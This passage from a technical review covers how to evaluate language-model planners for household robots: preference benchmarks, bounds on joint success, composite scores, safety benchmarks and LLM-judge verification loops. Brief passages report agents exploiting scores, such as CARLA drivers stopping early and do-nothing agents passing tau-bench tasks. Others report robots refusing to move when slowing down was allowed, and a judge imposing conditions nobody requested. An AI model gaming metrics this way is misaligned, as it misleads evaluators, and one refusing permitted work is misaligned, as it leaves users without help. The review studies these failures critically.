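Housekeep, Preference-based Planning, the ICLHF benchmark and AdaPlanBench all take preferences from people or models that are not affected by the robot's actions. Each kind of substitute for a real user distorts the measurement differently.

Pooled answers from strangers favour the most common habit. Suppose 60% of households keep their mugs in a cabinet and the benchmark counts only the cabinet as correct. A planner that always chooses the cabinet will score 100% but be wrong in 40% of homes. If ten kinds of object each had an independent 60/40 split, a planner that always chose the most common place would get all ten right in only 0.6% of homes (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). Accepting several places for each object, as Housekeep does, doesn't solve this. If both the cabinet and the table count as correct, the planner gets credit for putting a mug on the table even in a home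 where everyone wants it in the cabinet.

When researchers write the preferences, they know the right answer for each user, which makes scoring much less ambiguous. But the preferences they write may be mostly ordinary habits, as GPT-5.5's score of 82% without demonstrations suggests.

The preferences in AdaPlanBench can be unrealistic because models generated them as objections to sensible plans. In the hardest version of a task about opening a pickle jar, the simulated user refuses rubber grips, elastic bands, tapping the lid, wrench-like tools, single-purpose gadgets and several other methods. Some people would object to one or two of these, but it is hard to imagine anyone objecting to all of them. Annotators rated the simulated users' feedback 4.45 out of 5 for reasonableness on average. This suggests that the objections are reasonable individually, but people can find an objection reasonable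 without sharing it, so the rating doesn't show how common each one is.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are often softer and vaguer than the constraints in their benchmark. The simulated user also gives unusually good feedback. It clearly describes every violation of the kind it is reporting, and its preferences never change. A real person like Ben might overlook the fridge door in a written plan and complain only when he finds the milk there. The simulated user's clear feedback makes the benchmark easier than a real home, while the 22 objections per task make it harder. GPT-5's score of 67.75% is therefore not an estimate of how often it would satisfy a real household, which could be more or less often.

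Real residents would also have less patience. GPT-5 took an average of 6.2 turns per task, so someone would have to reject about five plans before each chore. Across the ten models, accuracy was strongly correlated (0.92) with the number of different user constraints a planner encountered per turn. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an ability to produce more varied plans. In a benchmark, a planner can discover a preference by violating it without inconveniencing anyone, but a resident would probably prefer a planner that asked one good question at the start.

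Evaluators could detect some of these problems without testing in people's homes. They could give a planner the same request for two users with opposite preferences and count a success only if the planner satisfies both. A planner that relies on common habits would then fail. Ana and Ben would make a good pair because she is happy with milk in the fridge door and he isn't.

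## Why the three results must be reported together

Joint success, the share of plans that pass all three tests, can't be calculated from separate averages. If 90% of a planner's plans are executable, 90% achieve the goal and 90% suit the residents, joint success could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how often the same plans fail more than one test.

### What separate averages leave open

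Suppose a share *E* of plans is executable and a share *C* is correct. A plan that passes both tests must pass each of them, so the joint share can't exceed the smaller of *E* and *C*. The joint share is lowest when no plan fails both tests, because the failures then add up to (1 − *E*) + (1 − *C*), which leaves *E* + *C* − 1. Therefore

max(0, *E* + *C* − 1) ≤ joint share ≤ min(*E*, *C*)

When GPT-3's steps were translated into allowed actions, 73% of its plans were executable and 66% were correct. The share that were both could be anywhere between 39%, if none of the plans that couldn't run were also incorrect, and 66%, if all of them were. Multiplying the two rates gives 48%, but this assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated. Raters liked 78% of GPT-3's untranslated plans, but only 8% could run, so at most 8% passed both tests.

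With *G* for goal achievement and *P* for preference alignment, the bounds for three tests are

max(0, *E* + *G* + *P* − 2) ≤ joint success ≤ min(*E*, *G*, *P*)

If a planner scores 80% on each of the three tests, the share of its plans that pass all three could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If it scores two-thirds on each, that share could be zero. A planner can even have higher average scores than another and still have fewer plans that pass all three. For example, if one planner scores 80% on each test and no plan fails more than one, only 40% of its plans pass all three. If another scores 75% on each test but the same quarter of its plans fails every time, 75% pass all three.

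The range narrows if the goal test passes only plans that ran to the end. Every plan that achieves the goal is then also executable, and only the overlap between *G* and *P* remains unknown. But the bounds hold only if all the scores come from the same plans, so they don't apply to an executability score from one benchmark and a preference score from another.

An evaluator who has the results for each plan can count the plans that pass every measure instead of calculating bounds. That count can be surprisingly low. In AdaPlanBench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied the constraints in 91% of tasks, but it both satisfied them and passed the quality ratings in only 35%.

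### Reporting the tests in order

Conditional reporting gives the share of plans that run, then the share of those that achieve the goal, then the share of those that fit the preferences. The three shares multiply to give joint success exactly, with no assumption about independence:

joint success = P(runs) × P(achieves goal | runs) × P(fits preferences | runs and achieves goal)

Here are two imaginary planners that each wrote 100 plans.

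| | Planner X | Planner Y |
|---|---|---|
| Executable | 80 | 50 |
| Executable and achieve the goal | 60 (75% of 80) | 48 (96% of 50) |
| Pass all three tests | 45 (75% of 60) | 45 (94% of 48) |

Planners X and Y both have a joint success of 45%, but they need different fixes. Half of Y's plans fail because a step is blocked, so a precondition checker might nearly double its score. The same checker would help X much less, because as many of X's plans fail by missing the goal as by having a blocked step, and 15 more fail because residents object to them.

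This method never scores a blocked plan on preference. Suppose one of X's plans picks up the milk, goes to the closed fridge and tries to open it while still holding the milk, which it would then put on the medicine shelf. The plan counts only as blocked. If an engineer fixes the order of steps in all 20 blocked plans, and all of them now achieve the goal but only 5 suit the residents, joint success rises from 45% to 50%. The preference score falls from 75% to 62.5% (50 of 80), so the planner seems to have become worse at meeting the residents' preferences, although the repaired plans put items where they would have put them before.

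For the same reason, Y's 94% doesn't show that it understands residents better than X. Its 48 scored plans may be for the easiest requests. X's 20 plans that ran but missed the goal also have no preference score, although a robot would carry them out and could annoy residents. Reporting the share of all plans that contain an objectionable step, including plans that fail, would help.

### The case for and against a single score

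The alternative is to combine everything into one number:

score = *w*₁*E* + *w*₂*G* + *w*₃*P*, where the weights add up to 1

Combining the three results into a single number makes planners easy to rank, and choosing the weights forces evaluators to state their priorities. It also gives partial credit, which is useful when joint success is close to zero for every planner. Economists have long made a similar argument for indices that summarise a whole country. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (2022) cites the OECD's view that people value these indices, despite their many deficiencies, because they make a lot of information easy to understand.

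In a weighted average, a high score on one test can offset a failure on another. A robot that does nothing has no blocked steps and violates no preferences, so it loses only the goal weight and scores 1 − *w*₂. Plan C, which puts the milk on the medicine shelf, loses only the preference weight and scores 1 − *w*₃. With equal weights, both get 67%. Raising the goal weight lowers the first score but leaves less weight for preferences, which raises the second. The two scores add up to 1 + *w*₁, so no choice of weights brings both below 50%.

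A rule against empty plans doesn't solve this, because a robot that walks to the fridge and stops would get the same score. Joint success gives both this robot and plan C zero if the goal test works, but some goal tests accept inaction. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the correct response to some requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, is to change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run satisfied 5 of the 115 retail tasks. A simple precaution is to run an empty plan through every test and publish its score.

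Multiplying the scores has also caused problems in driving research, although it seems stricter. The main score in the driving simulator CARLA is the percentage of the route completed times a penalty for infractions. In an earlier version, each infraction multiplied the score by a factor below 1. Suppose a car commits one infraction in every tenth of the route and each multiplies its score by 0.7. It would score about 10 if it stopped after 30% of the route and about 3 if it finished. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes how agents benefited from stopping early until the organisers changed the penalty.

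A gentler penalty has the opposite fault. *Safety2Drive* (2025) divides the route score by 1 plus the total infraction penalty, and hitting a pedestrian adds 1.0 to that total. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50 out of 100, the same as a car that drives half the route without an infraction and stops.

OpenAI described a possible solution when it released *Safety Gym*, a set of environments for training agents safely. If a car earns money for every trip and pays a fixed fine for every collision, it may learn to drive recklessly when trips pay well enough. OpenAI proposed choosing an acceptable collision rate first and adjusting the fine until the car meets it. For household plans, the equivalent is to apply the hard constraints first and use weights only to rank the remaining plans.

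A robot that refuses too often is a more realistic version of the robot that does nothing. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested language models as controllers of a humanoid robot in scripted text sessions. The rules capped the robot's speed at 30% when a person was between 0.5 and 1 metre away. The researchers counted moving at up to 30% as correct and refusing to move as overcompliance, which they describe as safe but unproductive. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently slowed down instead of refusing.

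Their study also shows how a combined score could hide a serious change. When they shortened the conversation history given to GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, its behavioural issues fell by at least 42%, but its safety violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session.

### Whether safer plans complete fewer tasks

Caution sometimes greatly reduces a planner's success rate. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) tested a navigation planner that can reject an instruction or ask for clarification. It planned 43% of feasible multi-step tasks correctly, compared with 80% for the best of the other planners. The researchers attribute the gap to its conservative strategy.

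Training can make plans safer with a much smaller trade-off. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafePlan-Bench, a set of 2,027 household tasks covering eight kinds of hazard, such as fire, falls and poisoning. Language models playing roles such as firefighter or parent helped generate the tasks. A program checks every action for hazards and then checks the final state, so it can catch both cleaner poured on the floor and a stove left on.

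Safe-Align trains a model on pairs of plans for the same task, one safe and one unsafe. It gives less weight to the opening steps the two plans share, so the model learns mainly from the point where the unsafe plan goes wrong.

In the 199 VirtualHome test cases, a plan succeeded if it could run and at some point made the same changes to the scene as a reference plan. The last column below is the product of the other two.

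| Planner | Completed the task | Safe, among completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, random example in prompt | 66.3% | 83.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4, most relevant example in prompt | 60.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Safe-Align | 69.3% | 98.6% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.4% | 92.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Safe-Align | 72.9% | 95.9% | 69.8% |
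| Mistral 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.4% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Safe-Align | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.8% |

With Safe-Align, the two Llama models each completed one fewer task. Mistral completed 13 fewer, and although it did nearly all of the rest safely, that was only three more safely completed tasks than before. GPT-4's completed plans were safer with the more relevant example, but it completed fewer tasks, so it did no better overall.

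The paper's headline improvement of 8.55 to 15.22 percentage points is the lead of Llama 3 with Safe-Align over the two versions of GPT-4, and it covers only the safety of completed plans. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, Safe-Align raised that measure by 4.3 points and the share of tasks completed safely by 2.5 points.

Across the three models, Safe-Align produced 43 more safe plans in total, but only 12 more that were both safe and successful. Most of the improvement in the overall safety rate therefore came from plans that didn't complete the task. The gain in safe and successful plans was only three to five per model in single runs, so it could be partly luck. Huang, Ding and colleagues scored the 2,027 benchmark tasks for safety alone, so those results can't show whether Safe-Align produces more plans that are both safe and successful.

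### Plans that work and are dangerous

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, April 2026), a much larger study, checked every plan for both goal achievement and safety. It introduced DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks, and tested 23 models on a hard subset of 1,044. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer is safe.

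The model sees the formal description of the task, including the fact that a child is near the table, but not the rule that makes the table dangerous. A deterministic program, which always gives the same verdict on the same plan, then runs two checks:

1. It applies the actions one by one and tests whether the plan can run and reaches the goal. Zhang and colleagues call this feasibility, *F*, so it combines executability with goal achievement.
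2. It adds to a danger counter whenever an action meets a hidden danger condition. A feasible plan is safe only if the counter is still at zero at the end. The share of plans that are feasible and safe is *S*.

They also report the conditional score, *S* ÷ *F*. To include plans that fail, they calculate "safety intention", *SI*. For this score, the program changes the state to satisfy each action's preconditions, lets the action take effect and checks the danger counter as usual.

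| Model | Feasible (*F*) | Feasible and safe (*S*) | Safe, among feasible | Safety intention (*SI*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 41.2% | 52.0% |
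| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 15.9% | 3.3% | 20.5% | 56.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview almost always reached the goal, but 28% of its plans were dangerous. An evaluator who measured only feasibility would rate it equal to GPT-5 and DeepSeek, although their shares of safe plans differ by 25 points. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, GPT-5 Mini's feasibility stayed nearly perfect, but its safety fell by 22.9 points.

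They find that *S* is close to *F* × *SI* across the 23 models (*R*² = 0.99) and conclude that larger open models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work. This is plausible, since safety intention ranged only from 38% to 57% among the 18 open models, while feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%. But the close fit is less impressive than it looks, because when *F* is near 100%, the bounds leave almost no room for *S* to differ from the product. For Llama 3.1 405B, where the bounds leave plenty of room, the product is 27.3% and *S* is 21.6%. For Qwen3 235B, the product is 9.0%, nearly three times the actual *S* of 3.3%.

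In both cases, feasible plans were dangerous more often than infeasible ones. About 64% of Llama's infeasible plans avoided danger, compared with 41% of its feasible ones. Dangerous plans may be easier to get right, since the safe plan typically needs one more action. Infeasible plans may also do too little to cause harm, and the formula for safety intention gives an empty plan the maximum score. However, Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the automatic label every time, so inactivity is probably not the whole explanation.

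The results do not suggest that a model must be less successful to be safer, since GPT-5 was the safest model and also ranked among the highest for feasibility. However, the researchers kept only tasks for which a planning program could find both a safe and an unsafe way to reach the goal, whereas real requests sometimes have no safe solution.

DESPITE also includes normative dangers, such as invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service. These are closer to preference alignment, though they concern shared norms rather than a particular household's wishes. GPT-5 planned safely in 87% of the tasks with physical dangers but only 64% of those with normative ones, even though it reached the goal in over 99% of both kinds.

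## How a language-model judge checks a plan before execution

DESPITE could score plans automatically because every task came with a written goal and written danger conditions. A resident's request to "put the milk away" comes with neither, so some systems use a second language model, the judge, to compare the request with what the plan would do and approve or reject the plan before the robot moves. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, such checks screen out bad plans and give the planner feedback for writing better ones.

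### The propose-and-judge loop

In its fullest form, the loop has five steps:

1. The planner receives the request, the skills and a description of the scene, and writes a plan.
2. A checker or simulator goes through the plan and tests each skill's preconditions. If a step is blocked, the planner gets an error message and tries again.
3. If every step runs, the judge receives the request and a description of the outcome.
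4. The judge returns a verdict and a reason.
5. If the verdict is a rejection, the reason goes into the planner's prompt and the planner revises the plan. The loop ends when the judge approves a plan or the rounds run out.

Suppose the planner starts with plan A. The simulator stops at "open fridge" and reports that the robot's hand is full. The planner then proposes plan B, in which every step runs, but the judge rejects it because the milk is on top of the fridge, not inside. On the third attempt the planner writes plan D, and the judge approves it. Without the reasons from the simulator and the judge, the planner would have had to guess what was wrong with plans A and B.

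Systems differ in what they do when the rounds of feedback run out. PerceptTwin, Gauthier and colleagues' system, allows five rounds and treats a plan that the judge still rejects as unfit to run, so the judge can stop the robot. The loop in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) returns the last version of the plan even if the judge still objects to it. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026), a system for a small robot arm, executes the best plan it has even if none has passed.

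### Judges that read only the plan

The simplest judge reads the request and the list of steps, without a simulator. Hariharan and colleagues tested four language models in this role on TEACh, a dataset of people controlling an agent through household tasks. They marked unnecessary and missing actions by hand in 100 episodes, which covered 15 tasks and contained 1,408 actions in total. The plans were records of what people had done rather than plans from a language model, and the researchers wanted to clean them up as training data.

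The judge comments on each action in the plan, marks those to remove and lists any that are missing. For example, it flagged a plan that switched off a microwave that had never been on, and another that sliced bread for a sandwich but never assembled the sandwich. A second model then edits the plan, and the two models repeat this process up to five times.

In the table, recall is the share of real errors that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were real errors. The ranges cover four different models used as the planner.

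| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, repeated | Precision, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Rule-based program | 22% | 71% | – | – |

The paper's headline figures of up to 90% recall and 100% precision combine the best results of two different judges. When GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall, a fifth of its flags were wrong. DeepSeek-R1's flags were almost always right, but it missed about a third of the errors. Repeating the process raised both recall and precision for Gemini 2.5, but DeepSeek-R1's recall stayed the same or fell.

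After three rounds, 96.5% of the plans had stopped changing. The share of correct plans may be lower, because the loop stops when the judge finds no more errors, and the judge can miss some.

Some of the judges' mistakes come from information missing from the text. In one episode, a person setting a dinner table picked up a plate, put it on the table and picked up a second plate. Both plates appeared in the text as "Plate", and the judge marked the second pick-up as unnecessary. A list of the objects in the room would have shown that there were two plates.

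A judge of this kind could break a plan that works. In plan E, the robot sets the milk on top of the fridge to free its hand for the door, then picks the milk up again. These two steps seem to cancel out, so a judge looking for unnecessary actions could easily remove them. The robot would then stand at a closed fridge with its hand full, as in plan A. Hariharan and colleagues report that judges sometimes flagged necessary preparation as redundant. Their prompt also doesn't say how many hands the agent has.

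Other judges check the plan only for safety. Khan, Andrev and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*, have one model give the planner safety feedback and another count violations of 15 risk criteria, such as working too close to a person. They used 40 tasks for one to three robots, in five scenes. The judge still counted an average of 17 to 20 violations per task with GPT-4o, depending on the scene, and 6 to 13 with DeepSeek-R1. In four of the scenes, GPT-4o's plans averaged more violations than steps, so the judge can apparently count a single step more than once. The count can help compare planners under the same judge, but it doesn't show whether a plan does what the user asked.

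### Judges that use logic

A language model can also translate a request into linear temporal logic. In this notation, F(*p*) means that *p* must be true at some point and G(*p*) means that *p* must be true throughout. "Put the milk away, but keep it off the medicine shelf" could become

F(milk in fridge) ∧ G(¬ milk on medicine shelf)

A model checker, a program that tests whether a formal description of a system satisfies a formula, can then give a definite answer. But the answer applies to the translation, which may differ from what the person meant.

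Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, translate the request but leave the checking to a language model. Their system works like this:

1. A language model turns the request into a formula. "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve).
2. A program checks the formula's syntax and, if it finds an error, asks for a new version up to three times.
3. The judge goes through the plan one action at a time. It sees the actions just before and after, and the terms that appear in the formula.
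4. For each action, it decides whether to keep it, move it, remove it or add a missing prerequisite. The system repeats this until the plan settles.

The tea formula doesn't specify an order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would also satisfy it. This makes little difference in VerifyLLM, because no program tests the plan against the formula. The judge receives only the formula's terms, as hints.

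The researchers' own results suggest that the hints do little. The researchers compared plans for VirtualHome tasks with reference plans, using the longest-common-subsequence score. Plans by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 0.072 before verification and 0.183 after Claude had revised them. Without the translation into logic, the revised plans still scored 0.178, so nearly all of the improvement came from a much stronger language model reading the plan.

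The revised plans were still poor. On average they lacked 10.2 of the reference actions, compared with 10.3 before revision, so the judge added almost nothing that was missing. Order errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, but this measure compares each plan with the reference position by position and counts every surplus step as an error, so deleting steps can lower it without improving the order of the rest. None of the scores comes from running a plan, so they can't show how many plans would work.

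*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model checker judges plans better than a language model does, using formal planning problems from PlanBench rather than household tasks. In one condition, the language model read each plan and classified it as valid or invalid. In the other, it translated the plan, its preconditions and its goal into a formal model, and a model checker determined whether the plan was valid.

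GPT-5 judged 99.6% of the plans correctly when it read them directly. With the model checker it judged 95.9% correctly, excluding the 6.9% of cases in which its translation couldn't be parsed. Counting those as errors would lower the figure to about 89%. Using the model checker also took three times as long. GPT-4o judged 80% correctly by reading and 52% with the model checker, which couldn't parse a third of its translations.

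This result probably doesn't carry over to a kitchen. PlanBench problems state every precondition and effect needed to check a plan, while an instruction like "Put the milk away" leaves most of them out. Another advantage of a formal model is that an engineer can inspect it, although Ramani and colleagues found that some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan.

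The person who made the request is well placed to notice a bad translation. In *VeriPlan* (2025), users write rules in ordinary language, and a language model fits them into templates for temporal logic. The system then shows the rules back to the user in ordinary language before a model checker tests the plan. This can test preference alignment, but only for preferences the user thought to mention.

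Even with the right rules, a formal check can fail because its description of the room is wrong. *SCOPE* (2026) runs formally validated plans in a household simulator. Some fail because the agent can't find an object, or because an action doesn't apply, such as opening a container that is already open. The system uses these failures to correct both the plan and the formal description.

### From a scan to a simulated room

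With a simulator, the judge can examine the result of a plan instead of working it out from the steps. The drawback is that someone usually has to build the simulated home. PerceptTwin builds it automatically from a robot's scan:

1. The robot records the room with its camera, and existing mapping software turns the recording into a map of objects. For each object, the map has a written description, cropped images and a cloud of 3D points that gives its position and rough shape.
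2. PerceptTwin finds a similar 3D model in a large database, or generates a new one from the images.
3. It scales and places each model to fit the points. If the map lacks relations such as "mug on top of table", it works them out from the positions.
4. A language model decides which skills apply to each object, given the object's description and facts about the robot, such as its height and number of arms. It also marks which objects can cut, such as knives.
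5. Fixed rules supply the preconditions of each skill.

For a scene with about 30 objects, this took around five minutes with models from the database and an hour with generated ones, which also required a powerful graphics processor. The generated models look more like the real objects. In one scene, the database version replaced a van with a pickup truck. The difference in appearance matters for a person watching the simulation but much less for the planner and the judge, which work from text.

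The judge cannot correct errors in the map. If the mapping software labels the milk as juice or misses the medicine, the judge checks the plan against that incorrect map.

### What PerceptTwin's judge receives

PerceptTwin writes out the state of the room as text before and after the plan, then keeps only the lines that differ. Gauthier and colleagues give the example of a robot picking up a mug: the mug is now in the hand, closer to the robot and no longer on the table. For plan B, the main difference would look roughly like this, with a minus for the old value and a plus for the new one:

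```
"milk": {
-   "isOnTopOf": ["counter"]
+   "isOnTopOf": ["fridge"]
}
```

The judge, GPT-5, receives these differences and the user's request, but has no other contact with the planner. It gives one of three verdicts, always with a reason:

- **Correct** means that the result matches the request and the judge found nothing unsafe.
- **Incorrect** means that the result doesn't match, as when the planner left the bell pepper on top of the cooler.
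- **Unsafe** means that the plan creates a danger. When the task was "prep the veggies", the judge objected that the robot had used a knife about 0.75 metres from a person, and recommended moving the work elsewhere.

Listing only the differences keeps the text short and draws attention to what the plan changed. But like any test of the final state, it misses whatever the plan does and later undoes, such as putting the milk on the medicine shelf for a minute. Gauthier and colleagues note that the judge can instead check the state after every skill, though this takes more computation.

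The list also can't include facts that the simulation doesn't track. A contaminated cutting board would look the same as a clean one unless someone had added contamination as a property, as in SIMMER.

### PerceptTwin's results

Gauthier and colleagues tested the loop on five tasks. Two involved stacking coloured blocks in a given order. The other three were prepping vegetables, putting a pepper in a cooler, and prepping the vegetables and then putting them in the cooler. The planner was a language model with a set of prompts and no other planning software. Three models each attempted every task with five random seeds, for a total of 25 runs per model. Each run allowed up to five rounds of feedback.

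| Planner | Success of the first plan | Success after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% (6 of 25) | 88% (22 of 25) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% (2 of 25) | 48% (12 of 25) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% (0 of 25) | 12% (3 of 25) |

The average gain was about 39 percentage points. The hardest task was to prep the vegetables and put them in the cooler, which takes a one-armed robot at least 17 steps. GPT-5 failed it on all five first attempts and succeeded in four of five runs after feedback.

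With only 25 runs, GPT-5's true success rate after feedback could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%, even if the runs were independent. The runs repeated five tasks, so they are weak evidence about how the loop would perform on other chores.

The researchers scored success in simulation, counting a plan as successful if it met all the goal conditions. The paper doesn't report running approved plans on a physical robot. It also doesn't describe a separate program that tests the goal conditions for each task, so the scores seem to depend on the judge's verdicts and the researchers' own check of them.

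In a manual review of all the judge's final answers, the only errors in the five main tasks were two mistaken rejections. Both involved the tower with yellow on black on blue. The judge required the tower to stand inside a cardboard box, a condition that wasn't in the request. It didn't make this mistake with the other tower. PARTNR's model-written tests were often too narrow in the same way. In a feedback loop, the planner may then change a good plan to satisfy a condition that the judge added.

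A sixth task gave the system a deliberately harmful request. The judge reliably flagged the harmful plans, but it used "unsafe" and "incorrect" interchangeably.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge, because the study has no comparison with a planner that received only the simulator's error messages, or one that got five more attempts without feedback. The judge's contribution probably varied by task. Most of the failures with the pepper were blocked steps, which the simulator could report without a judge. In the vegetable-prepping task, the judge intervened seven times over unsafe use of the knife near a person, which the simulator's preconditions don't cover.

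The planner also has to be able to use the feedback. GPT-5 Nano had the same GPT-5 judge as the larger models and still failed 22 of 25 runs. All three planners are 2025 models, so current planners may well start from a higher success rate and gain less from a judge.

### People watching the simulation

Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether the simulation helps people check plans. They asked 93 participants to predict whether a plan would succeed. Everyone saw a picture of the scene and either a video of the scanned points or a simulated video of the robot carrying out the plan. Three of the five plans had a step that couldn't run. The other two ran to the end, but only one produced the right result.

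Participants did better with the simulated video on both kinds of plan, but the difference was statistically significant only for plans with a blocked step. The size of the difference is uncertain because Gauthier and colleagues report a gain of up to 8% on their project page and up to 18% in the paper. The simulated video could also display an error message when a step failed, so participants may have read the answer instead of working it out.

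A simulator needs a judge only for plans that run to the end. The study had just two such plans, too few to show a modest benefit, so it provides little evidence about whether a video could help a person judge them.

### Judging predicted images

In PerceptTwin, slicing a pepper changes only the simulation's text record, so the judge can't use pictures to check whether the robot has done it. Verify2Act instead checks plans using predicted images, represented as numerical features. A vision-language model proposes three plans, and a second network predicts how the camera's view would change after each step. A trained critic, which is not a language model, then scores whether the predicted steps follow from one another and whether the last one meets the goal.

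Eze and Crick's critic compares the words of the goal with each small patch of the image because it has to keep track of where things are. If it averaged the features over the whole image, "red left of blue" and "blue left of red" would look nearly the same.

The form of the input greatly affected accuracy. On 42 real scenes with coloured blocks, the system ranked a correct plan first in 71% of cases when it worked from the camera image, and in 98% when software first redrew the scene in the style of the training images. Random choice would have given about 6%. These scores are for three pick-and-place skills that the system had trained on, whereas a language-model judge can at least attempt any request.

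### Which of the three tests each judge performs

| Judge | Executability | Goal achievement | Preference alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hariharan and colleagues | Only contradictions and gaps visible in the text | Partly, by finding missing actions | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Partly, where a bad sequence is also a risk | No | Safety only |
| Grigorev and colleagues | Partly, from the order of actions and likely prerequisites | Partly, by comparing actions with the request | No |
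| Ramani and colleagues, with model checker | Yes, if the translation is right | Yes, if the translation is right | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues | No, the simulator does this | Yes, from the simulated result | Safety, but no resident's own preferences |
| Eze and Crick | Partly, from whether the predicted steps are consistent | Yes, from the predicted image | No |

Gauthier and colleagues say their judge checks whether a plan fits human preferences, but the examples they report all concern physical danger. They gave the judge no information about what a particular household wants. For plan C, the judge's input would show that the milk had moved from the counter to the medicine shelf in the fridge. The judge might reject the plan because people generally keep food and medicine apart, or approve it because the milk is in the fridge, as the resident asked.

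The judge would have even less information for assessing plan D, since nothing in the request or the state of the room shows that Ben objects to milk in the door. Its verdict would account for such preferences only if someone added them to its prompt and it applied them correctly.

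## How much a judge's approval tells us

When the judge approves plan D, the resident needs to know how likely the plan is to be good. That depends on the judge and on how often the planner writes good plans.

### Approval precision

Approval precision is the share of approved plans that really pass. Three numbers determine it:

- *b*, the share of the planner's plans that are good
- *t*, the share of good plans that the judge approves
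- *f*, the share of bad plans that the judge approves.

Among all plans, a share *bt* is good and approved, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* is bad and approved. By Bayes' rule,

precision = *bt* ÷ (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 30 of 100 plans are good, and the judge approves 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. It approves 27 good plans and 7 bad ones, so its precision is 27 ÷ 34, or 79%, a big improvement on the 30% from running every plan. But about a fifth of its approvals are wrong, even though it judges 90% of plans correctly.

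The same judge would have a precision of 50% if a tenth of the plans were good, and 97% if four-fifths were. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for mathematical reasoning, where the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises as the model gets weaker. A precision measured on easy chores will therefore overstate the precision on hard ones, even if the judge is equally good at both.

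Better planners should raise precision, but probably by less than the formula suggests, because *f* can change too. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined three sets of programming problems and confirmed an earlier finding that wrong answers from more capable models pass the checks more often. In the example, doubling the share of good plans to 60% would raise precision to 93% if *f* stayed at 10%. If *f* rose to 35%, precision would stay at 79%.

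A judge's precision can also be high mainly because most of the plans it sees are correct. In Eze and Crick's tests on a robot arm, the robot ran 60 plans that their trained critic had approved, and all were correct. But the planner got 56 of 60 right without the critic, so approving every plan would have given a precision of about 93%.

### Repeated attempts

Most systems let the planner try again after a rejection. If each attempt is independent and the judge approves a share *s* of plans, the chance that it approves one within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a good plan is

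P(good plan approved) = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

In the example, *s* is 34%. The table shows what happens to a task when the planner stops at the first approved plan.

| Setting | Good plan approved | Bad plan approved | No plan approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 27.0% | 7.0% | 66.0% | 79% |
| Up to five attempts | 69.5% | 18.0% | 12.5% | 79% |
| Up to five, half the tasks too hard for the planner | 45.9% | 23.9% | 30.2% | 66% |
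| Up to five, stricter judge | 67.4% | 4.5% | 28.1% | 94% |

With five attempts, the share of tasks with an approved plan rises from 34% to about 87%, but the share with a wrongly approved plan rises from 7% to 18%. Precision stays the same because every attempt has the same odds, so further attempts could not bring the success rate above 79%.

The third row is more realistic, because a planner that fails once at a task is more likely to fail at it again. Here the planner writes good plans 60% of the time for half the tasks and never for the other half, so the average is still 30%. For the tasks where the planner always fails, the judge keeps rejecting plans until it approves a bad one or the attempts run out. Precision falls to 66%, although the judge is no worse than before.

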